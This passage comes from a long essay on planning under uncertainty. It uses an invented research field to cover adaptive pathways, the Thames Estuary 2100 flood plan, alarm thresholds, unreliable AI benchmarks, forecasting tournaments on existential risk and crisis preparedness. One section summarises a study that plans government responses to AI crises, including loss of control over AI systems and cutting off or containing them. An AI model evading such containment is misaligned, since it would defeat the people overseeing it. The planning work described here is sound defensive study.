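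The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each line is an action, the end of the line is its tipping point, and the transfer stations show which other actions are still available. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Switching to action B would gain only about five more years, while A and D would last the whole century, as would C in all but one scenario. A scorecard beside the map gives the costs and side effects of each route. A planner might reasonably choose C if it is cheap and a later transfer to A is still possible.

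The map also shows which choices rule out others. Haasnoot and colleagues apply the method to the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. As the sea rises, the Netherlands could let the lake rise with it or install large pumps to keep it at its present level. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more water.

A planner has to start the next action at least one lead time before the current one reaches its tipping point. Suppose the invented field expects its research questions to last until year 8, but possibly only until year 6, and needs three years to agree on new ones. To be safe, it has to start on the second agenda at the end of year 3, just as it finishes the first.

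The evidence for both methods is thin. Haasnoot and colleagues tried theirs on a simplified version of a real problem and call this a first, tentative test. They also quote Dewar and colleagues' warning that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The longest-running practical example is probably Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect London from the sea. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. Walls along the river hold back ordinary high tides. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in east London, closes when the water is likely to go over the walls upstream.

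As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often. The agency wants to average no more than 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. The number of closures is therefore a signpost, and an average of 50 a year is the tipping point for the present walls. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides.

The Environment Agency follows ten indicators in its flood planning for the Thames Estuary, including sea level, the condition of the defences and public attitudes to flooding. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), these reviews change when the defences must reach the required heights, but not the heights themselves.

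The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the first full update changed.

| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040, with 5 years of planning | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years of planning |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
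| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Options for the barrier | Two favourites | All still open |

The upstream deadline moved because of a better forecast. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates many possible futures using storm surges, tidal cycles and the accuracy of flood forecasts as well as sea level. The model projected that closures would reach the limit earlier than the agency had thought, partly because tides peak in some years.

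The other two timing changes had more to do with how long the work takes. The barrier's replacement is still due in 2070, but the agency now wants 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. Downstream, the deadline is still 2040, but the longer planning period means starting between 2025 and 2030 instead of 2035. Monitoring sea level alone would not have revealed either change. The invented field should also track its own lead times, because if its students start taking six years to graduate, it has to recruit a year earlier.

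Keeping every barrier option open also means reserving riverbank land for each one, although demand for that land is very high. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the agency needs the right to land for all of the options until it chooses one.

The reviews haven't gone entirely to plan. The agency cancelled its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic, and it could not tell whether an increase in river flows was lasting or due to chance. It planned to publish the update in 2022 but didn't until April 2023. Its partners complained that responsibilities were unclear, and the update tried to clarify them. The reviews have continued, though, and in August 2026 the agency added a summary of the 15-year review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (Environment Agency, 2023) page.

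The plan has shown that a public body can keep revising its dates for over a decade, but not yet that it will pay for the expensive steps on time, since most of them lie ahead. Reviews every five years also suit sea-level rise better than they would suit most research fields. The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, and measurements there go back to 1911. A field that faces a capability jump may have no such record and only months to respond.

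### How sure does a field have to be?

Suppose moving four of the invented field's researchers to urgent work for a year costs $1 million, including the disruption to their own projects. If a shock really is coming, the move avoids a loss of $5 million, or 20 researcher-years spent on questions that no longer matter. If the chance of the shock is *p*, the move saves *p* × $5 million on average. It is worth making when that exceeds $1 million, so *p* has to be above 20 per cent. In general, a field should act when:

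chance of the shock > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Now suppose a shock of this kind comes in 5 per cent of years. Moving people every year as a precaution would be a waste, because it would cost $1 million to save an average of $250,000. But the field has a signpost that gives an alarm before 80 per cent of shocks and a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet years. Over 1,000 years, the signpost would catch 40 of the 50 shocks and give 95 false alarms in the 950 quiet years. A shock would therefore follow 40 of its 135 alarms, or 29.6 per cent.

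The field should act on the alarm because the chance that it is real, about 30 per cent, is above the 20 per cent threshold for acting, even though seven alarms in ten are false. Acting on an alarm gains the field about $480,000 on average. If the signpost gave false alarms in more than about 17 per cent of quiet years, the field would do better to ignore it.

People may find this hard to accept after a few alarms. There is about a 50 per cent chance that the first two will both be false, which would make the director look foolish and annoy the four researchers. Telling everyone beforehand how many false alarms to expect would help.

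The same figures limit how much a field should spend on monitoring. Acting on every alarm avoids an average loss of $200,000 a year and costs $135,000, so the signpost is worth $65,000 a year. That would pay for about a quarter of one researcher's time, so a field that employed two people to watch this one signpost would lose money.

Adding a second signpost can nearly double that value. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, acting only when both give an alarm is worth $118,500 a year. The field would miss more shocks but waste much less on false alarms. Waiting for the second alarm is better as long as the delay loses less than a third of the $5 million that acting would save.

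A second independent alarm can also bring experts who disagree about the odds to the same decision. The experts who gave a 5 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of a breakthrough before year 8 implied yearly chances of about 0.7 and 16 per cent. After one alarm, the first expert should put the chance of a breakthrough that year at 6 per cent and the second at 60 per cent, so they would still disagree about moving the researchers. After two independent alarms, even the first expert should put it at about 32 per cent, and both would move them. The last trigger in the field's table therefore requires two testers with different methods. If both used the same benchmark, the second report would add very little.

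### When the measurements run out

Tests of AI progress can become unreliable as models improve, which makes them harder to use as signposts for changing course. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had already reached at least 16 hours.

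*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, planners should rethink any plan that assumes a long wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two working weeks are 80 hours, but METR's measurement of the length of task AI systems can complete, the best-known one, has a limit of 16 hours. If that length doubles about every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), systems would take about nine months to get from 16 hours to 80. During that time, METR's measurement could not show how close they were to the trigger.

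Measurements can also change after they are published. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, and in March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A planner with a trigger at 300 minutes would have acted in January and might have learned in March that the model had never reached it.

Other signposts are useful only briefly. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed FrontierMath among the benchmarks designed to last much longer than usual. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and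 Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best systems. The rise took 14 months, so a field that checked every two years could have missed it. The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the benchmark in June to deal with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

The experts who set triggers also tend to underestimate the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records both underestimated how fast scores on certain benchmarks would rise. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the other forecasters didn't.

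A signpost that has reached its limit is dangerous because people may still be reassured when it raises no alarm. In the earlier example, a year without an alarm from a working signpost lowers the chance of a shock from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the signpost can no longer detect anything, the chance stays at 5 per cent. The field could give each signpost an expiry date and set its triggers well inside the range it can measure. For example, it could start looking for a replacement for a benchmark when the best score passes 50 per cent. It could also keep its own 20 problems unpublished so that no developer can train a system on them, although such a small set will give only a rough measure.

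### Different evidence for different decisions

Even a good measurement of AI capability is the wrong trigger for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues divide policies into three kinds according to the evidence that should trigger them. Language models did most of the drafting, and researchers directed and checked it, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

Security measures should respond, before a system is released, to what it has been shown to do. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists. Planners also have to consider whether this ability makes a difference in practice, since an attacker may face other obstacles.

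Help for workers can depend on observed economic effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages. Many impressive systems take years to change how firms work, so a benchmark score would be a poor reason to start retraining people. But retraining and unemployment schemes also take years to set up, so governments have to build them before those effects appear. Sarma and colleagues admit that gradual adjustment may fail if AI suddenly replaces a lot of office work.

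There is a persuasive case that no event should trigger a change in a field's total budget for research and training. These investments take years to pay off, and stopping and starting them whenever forecasts change wastes much of the money. The case is weaker for keeping the same division of the budget among subjects, because a breakthrough can change which subjects should be funded.

The invented field would warn officials when testers find a new dangerous ability, wait until people are using the technology before studying its effects on jobs, and admit doctoral students every year regardless of the latest benchmark results.

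The review recommends concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, but warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because people can't specify the right threshold in advance, disagree about how much it matters once it is crossed, and need to fit the response to circumstances they couldn't foresee.

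They may be right about large responses, but the same history supports the opposite conclusion. If nobody has agreed to do anything at a threshold, people can easily pass it and explain afterwards why it didn't matter. A sensible compromise is to make small steps automatic and leave large ones to judgement. The invented field's trigger on research questions does this by guaranteeing a review within 60 days and a pause in new theses, without fixing the new questions in advance.

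### Promises that weaken as the trigger approaches

A trigger works only if people act on it, and they have more reason to back out as it gets closer. They get credit for being responsible when they promise to change course, while any losses are still distant. Once the trigger is near, those losses are imminent, and the people who will bear them are often the ones who decide whether to keep the promise.

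Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a prominent example. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its more capable models, but a new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic said that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

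The argument has some force. A pause that only changed which company was ahead might not make anyone safer, and keeping a promise that has become harmful is not obviously good. A limited promise that a company will keep may also be more useful than an ambitious one that it won't. But Anthropic already had competitors when it first made the pledge, so it could have included the condition from the start. Anyone who relied on the pledge, such as an official who thought a law less urgent because of it, has lost time to act. The company also has a large stake in how people judge whether its lead is significant. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change came from new information and how much from the approaching prospect of having to pause, so they have good reason to trust similar promises from any company less.

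The Thames plan keeps its required wall heights fixed but revises the dates as the evidence changes. This makes the plan harder to weaken quietly, because anyone who wanted lower walls would have to argue for more flooding. The invented field could also fix its standard, such as having advice ready before a law passes, and revise the dates and methods. It should state any exceptions when it first makes the promise, even if that makes the promise less impressive.

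It can also make backing out harder. A funder could set aside the $1 million for moving the four researchers and release it when both testers report, so that nobody has to raise the money at that point. The move would then go ahead unless the board voted against it within 30 days and published its reasons. The person who declares that the trigger has been reached should not run the project that would lose the researchers. These rules will sometimes force the field to act on a false alarm, which the earlier calculation allows for.

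If the field is only 50% likely to act on its triggers, they are worth half as much, and other organisations would be unwise to plan around them. The field can build some trust by keeping its smaller promises first. The 60-day trigger for late funding will probably be the first to be met, and a hiring freeze that starts on day 60 would give people a reason to believe the field will act on the other triggers in the table.

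## How should planners treat events too rare to forecast well?

The signpost calculation for the invented field used two assumed figures, the share of years with a shock (5 per cent) and how often the field's alarm is wrong. For a rarer event, such as fraud by the main funder or an accident that leads to a ban on the research, nobody has either figure. Some researchers think planners should work on better estimates, while others think such estimates are hopeless and planners should make themselves less vulnerable instead.

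### Why small probabilities are hard to estimate

Suppose a field has gone 20 years without losing its main funder. If the chance of losing it is *p* each year, the chance of 20 years without a loss is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence planners can rule out only yearly chances above about 14 per cent. They would need about 300 years without a loss to rule out a yearly chance above 1 per cent.

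Feedback on forecasts is just as slow. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an event at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, ten years without the event are only about 1.5 times as likely if the first is right as if the second is. The Brier score, the usual way to grade forecasters, doesn't help much either. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Putting a 1 per cent risk at zero worsens the score by only 0.0001 on average, while saying 40 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much. Forecasters can therefore score very well while ignoring rare events. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar point, and quotes a 2013 remark by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to test probability judgements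 below 1 per cent in a tournament.

The wording of a question can also change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. A follow-up survey asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two medians can't both be good estimates, though experts with settled views may be less easily swayed by wording.

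For some events, the size of the loss is even harder to estimate than the probability. Deaths in pandemics and wars, for example, follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases account for most of the total. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) consider a distribution in which a fifth of the cases make up four fifths of the total. An average from it would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They estimate that the distribution of pandemic deaths has no finite average, so even unlimited data would not produce a reliable one.

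### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to forecast such events ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, who had very good records on questions that resolved within about two years. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages designed to reward convincing explanations as well as accuracy.

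The organisers knew that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (March 2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had attributed this to slow feedback and the difficulty of finding short-term events that indicate long-term ones.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

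| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

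The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. Some participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to a forecast and forgetting the subject by then.

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts working on their own subjects had been almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress and were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.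 The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This again shows the weakness of the Brier score, which over two or three years makes ignoring rare events look like skill. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

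The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about long-term risks. The next large set of answers is due in 2030, and those will still mostly concern ordinary events. The invented field therefore can't use forecasters' track records to choose between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

### Better forecasts or less exposure?

Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks that forecasting tournaments answer the wrong question. They ask how likely a loss is to pass some threshold *K*, when what matters is how large the losses beyond *K* are. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss from events beyond the threshold as

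expected loss = *K* × P(loss > *K*) + ∫ P(loss > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

People calculate the first term when they multiply a probability by a typical loss. For Pareto distributions, a common fat-tailed family, the second term equals the first divided by α − 1, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. Suppose two risks each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of costing more than $5 million. The first term is $50,000 for both. The second term adds $25,000 for a risk with an α of 3, but about $385,000 for one with an α of 1.13, as in the distribution that needs 10¹⁴ observations. Planners could not tell which risk was worse from the 1 per cent chance alone, even if they had forecast it perfectly.

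This correction is important for anyone who studies pandemics or wars. It applies less to a research field's own survival, because the invented field can lose only what it has. For many of its rare shocks, such as the host university closing, the maximum loss is fairly clear, and the probability matters a great deal.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that planners should reduce their exposure to such events. The Dutch, for example, build their dykes for extreme sea levels, not average ones. Similarly, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should leave the plane before takeoff, and greater doubt makes the decision easier. When a threat could spread through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues want "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk. They limit this demand to threats that multiply, like a contagious disease, because some warnings are frivolous.

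Tetlock, a psychologist, developed superforecasting with Barbara Mellers and others in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that they never meant to measure extreme losses, and that their approach and Taleb's fit together. Better forecasters catch more real threats for a given number of false alarms. In the paper's illustration, to catch 84 per cent of real threats, superforecasters would raise an alarm in 50 per cent of the other cases, and ordinary forecasters in 67 per cent. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and Taleb's work is about accepting more of them when the stakes are high.

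These figures are rough approximations from questions whose answers experts had thought 10 to 90 per cent likely. The same skill looks much less useful when the risk is 1 per cent. Suppose superforecasters catch half the real threats and raise false alarms in 16 per cent of quiet years, which is another point on the same curve. After an alarm, the chance of the event is about 3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for ordinary forecasters, who would raise false alarms in 31 per cent of quiet years to catch as many threats. The superforecasters' alarm is more informative, but it is still wrong about 97 times out of 100. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how quickly.

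Taleb and colleagues reject the compromise. Taleb and Tetlock even disagree about what their joint 2013 paper said. Tetlock thinks it called the approaches complementary, and Taleb thinks it said the opposite. Taleb's side asks whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent would change any real decision. Tetlock's side asks what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 per cent.

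The field's rule for acting on an alarm sets a threshold equal to the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided, and a new estimate matters only if it crosses that threshold. If a precaution costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5 per cent, so the pandemic estimate would change the decision and the naval one wouldn't. Taleb's question is a fair criticism of forecasters who refine numbers that no decision depends on, but it doesn't show that estimates are useless.

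Tetlock's side also argues more convincingly that nobody can do without probabilities. As with the minimax regret rule, a choice implies a probability even if nobody writes one down. Tetlock and colleagues point out that without some judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to particle colliders. Taleb's approach works best where reducing exposure costs so little that even a very low probability estimate would justify it, as with keeping a second copy of the field's data in another city.

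New statistical tools may narrow the disagreement. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a way to test the reliability of extreme-event forecasts, but adds that no method yet exists for correcting forecasts that fail.

### The case for general preparation

An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has an 11.4 per cent chance of happening at least once during the invented field's 12-year plan, since 1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114. If the field faces ten such events and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or 70 per cent. Most planners would reasonably give any single event low priority, but the field should expect at least one of the ten to happen.

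As with the three funders, a shared cause makes bad years rarer but worse. In the middle column below, half of each event's risk comes from a single cause, such as a war, that would trigger all ten events.

| Over 12 years | Independent | Half from a shared cause | One cause for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one event | 70% | 48% | 11% |
| Chance of all ten in the same year | Almost none | 6% | 11% |
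| Average number of events | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose each of the ten events would cost the field $5 million. A preparation that halves the cost of one particular event would save an average of $300,000 over the 12 years. A general preparation that cuts the cost of each event by a fifth would save an average of $1.2 million.

The general preparation keeps this advantage if it works equally well for several events at once. If the same few people would have to deal with every event, so that it can help with only one a year, it saves about $1.15 million when the events are independent, $640,000 when half the risk is shared and $120,000 when they have a single cause. In the last case, the specific preparation is better. A field that relies on general preparation should check whether it could handle two emergencies in the same month.

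### Capability-based planning

Defence planners have turned this reasoning into a method called capability-based planning, which starts from what an organisation must be able to do instead of from a prediction of what will happen. Davis set it out for the US Department of Defense in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). The aim is to have capabilities that suit a wide range of circumstances, on a budget that forces planners to choose among those capabilities. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) says that planning for single scenarios was a bigger problem with the earlier method than considering threats.

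Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows what can go wrong when planners prepare for a single scenario. Influenza headed the national list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations for it did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the method to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over AI systems, a seizure of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a system's computing power.

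For each capability in each scenario, the researchers ask whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate how effective the capability would be and how much damage using it would do, each on a scale of one to three. A government can apply any decision rule to the finished grid.

So far, 13 of the 65 capabilities have been rated, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share. The ratings also suggest that governments could improvise more in a biological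 or cyber crisis than in the other two kinds. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute.

If a response needs 12 things, having most of them may achieve very little. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being in place, the chance of having all 12 is only 28 per cent, as with the 12 assumptions in the invented field's roadmap.

Mengesha and colleagues say they treat their ranking as tentative, with good reason. They rated the capabilities themselves. They also gave every scenario equal weight, which avoids forecasting but means that the choice of scenarios determines the result. As they point out, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list concerned terrorism, and the list was weighted toward terrorism too. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one for their own set, which suits a world of rapid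 AI progress better than one of slow progress.

The researchers probably also favour coordination by assuming, when they rate a capability, that the capabilities needed after it are already in place. Mobilising institutions looks valuable if those institutions can then contain an AI system, but much less so if they can't. Coordination's top ranking therefore doesn't mean that a government should start with it and do nothing else. The researchers' first recommendations, such as deciding in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, are still sensible because they cost little.

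The invented field could make a much smaller grid in an afternoon, with ten rare shocks across the top and the abilities it might need down the side. Being able to reach every researcher within a day would help in nearly every shock, and so would having someone with authority to move money quickly. The first is easy to improvise, but the second may require changing the field's legal arrangements, so it is the better one to prepare in advance. The field should also roughly estimate each ability's cost, which the AI grid leaves out.

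### Pre-mortems, red teams, exercises and reserves

Several cheaper practices can reveal weaknesses that a grid misses. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. A red team looks for ways to defeat the plan. In an exercise, people act out their response to an invented emergency. The field can also keep an unallocated reserve, money with no assigned purpose, to spend on whatever goes wrong.

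A researcher costs the field about $1,000 per working day. The last column shows how likely each practice must be to prevent a $5 million loss in order to cover its cost.

| Practice | Assumed effort | Cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | 10 people for half a day | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Red team | 3 people for two weeks | $30,000 | 0.6% |
| Exercise | 40 people for a day, plus 20 days of preparation | $60,000 | 1.2% |
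| Unallocated reserve | $500,000 held for a year, with a tenth of its value lost through delay | $50,000 | 1.0% |

The pre-mortem has some experimental support. Collins, in *The premortem*, describes a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. A pre-mortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. The study shows that the technique makes people less confident, which is useful if they were overconfident and may be enough to justify half a day's work. It doesn't show that pre-mortems make plans succeed, because the students never carried out the plan.

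The main evidence for red teams is that serious organisations use them. In 2026 the British government used one for the first time in its assessment of 23 emergency response capabilities. A red team's results depend heavily on who is in it. People who helped write the plan share its assumptions, and people who report to its director may be reluctant to find problems.

Exercises can reveal faults, but somebody has to correct them afterwards. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Most of the recommendations had not been fully carried out when COVID-19 arrived. The field should budget for correcting the faults as well as for the exercise.

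An unallocated reserve works well alongside general preparation because it doesn't depend on prediction. It is also the easiest of the four to lose, because some good project could always use the money now. To protect it, the field could require two people from different institutions to approve any spending from it.

### When should a tiny probability not decide?

Suppose someone tells the invented field's planners that a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100 million a year, ten times the field's budget. This seems to show that the field should work on nothing else.

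A one-in-a-million annual risk with an expected loss of $100 million a year doesn't justify spending that much on prevention, because the field can't eliminate the whole risk. If spending $1 million would reduce the risk by a thousandth, the expected gain is only $100,000, and the field should spend the money elsewhere. The estimate may also be unreliable. Nobody can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion by looking at past cases, and at one in a billion the expected loss is only $100,000 a year. If rewording a question can change answers by a factor of 750,000, the estimated loss may depend mostly on the wording.

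Some precautions also carry a tiny chance of causing the disaster they are meant to prevent. Research on how an attacker might misuse the technology could teach an attacker something useful. If the research is about as likely to cause an attack as to prevent one, its expected harm and benefit roughly cancel out, however large the loss from an attack would be.

These objections don't apply to every small probability. A risk of one in a thousand becomes a 9.5 per cent risk when taken every year for a century, so a planner should add up repeated exposures before calling a risk tiny. Taleb's restriction to threats that multiply is also a useful test. A contagious disease or self-copying software can grow from a small event into a vast one by a known mechanism, which many worst-case stories lack.

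Governments sometimes set a minimum likelihood for the risks they plan for. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. They object that this excludes the sort of risk that advanced AI presents. The minimum likelihood may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, and the experts' 3 per cent is about 1 in 2,600. Both are well above the minimum, so officials who trust either group could include the risk without settling which is right. The two-year limit would still exclude it unless they thought the danger was that close.

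## How can a field prepare to act in a crisis?

In most emergencies a field has to protect its own people and money. Some crises also make officials who have ignored a field for years want its help. The invented field's roadmap doesn't include advising officials until years 8 to 12. If a serious accident with the technology happened in year 3, the field might have only a few days to offer something useful before officials turned to somebody else.

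### When do disasters change policy?

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how policy windows open. He saw problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. People start to worry about a problem, specialists work out proposals for their own reasons, and elections and public opinion change what politicians will accept. A window opens when the three streams meet, and it may close before anyone can write a new proposal. A disaster draws attention to a problem and may change the politics, but somebody needs to have a proposal ready already.

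*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the first essay in a series on AI policy after a crisis, gives three American examples of proposals prepared before a crisis and used after it. The Treasury had drafted a three-page proposal months before the financial collapse of 2008, and Congress largely built its bank rescue around it. A commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. After 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks.

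According to the essay, all three laws grew out of relationships inside government, so they are weak evidence of what an outside research field could achieve. They are also all cases where a prepared proposal became law, and nobody has counted the proposals that didn't. The cybersecurity law took more than a year, and the New Deal began more than three years after the crash of 1929. A field that misses the first week of a crisis may therefore get another chance, provided somebody keeps working on the subject after press coverage fades.

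The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, compared the aftermath of earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. Earthquakes repeatedly led to new laws. California passed one on school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and others on hospitals and construction near faults after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but no equivalent for wind damage until 2004. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as these earthquakes did.

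He gives much of the credit to organised experts. American seismologists founded their society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, when many local boosters were denying the danger. They and the engineers who joined them later kept earthquakes on the agenda between disasters. At congressional earthquake hearings that weren't about a particular earthquake, witnesses mostly discussed the national research programme, while witnesses at hurricane hearings discussed disaster relief whether or not a storm had just struck.

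But Birkland lists other differences. Earthquakes come without warning, which makes people dread them more. Many of the large ones struck a single state, which could learn from each. Stronger buildings are also easier to sell to voters than limits on where people may build. The experts probably don't account for the whole difference. The kind of damage matters as well. In *After Disaster*, which also covers oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland concluded that public anger over the highly visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation.

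### Work on a scale of days to months

The seismologists had decades between disasters to prepare. *Hinges and crises* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) is more concerned with what people can do once a crisis has begun. Written for people who try to influence the long-term future, it sorts work by how long it takes to observe a situation, make sense of it, decide and act. Its readers were used to projects that take years or decades, such as basic research, building a community or writing a book, and few had the skills to go through the whole cycle in months, weeks or days. If 50 people from five organisations have to agree before anyone acts, they will be too late for a crisis that changes every week.

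Much of what people need to act quickly in a crisis is the same for every subject. For example, people who work on pandemics and people who work on AI both need to know how a government can pass emergency rules within days.

Jan Kulveit, who worked on AI safety, had tried crisis work during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to his *What we tried*, he expected the official disease models to serve rich countries first and to offer single predictions when governments needed to compare policies. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to address this, then recruited colleagues and friends for a project called Epidemic Forecasting.

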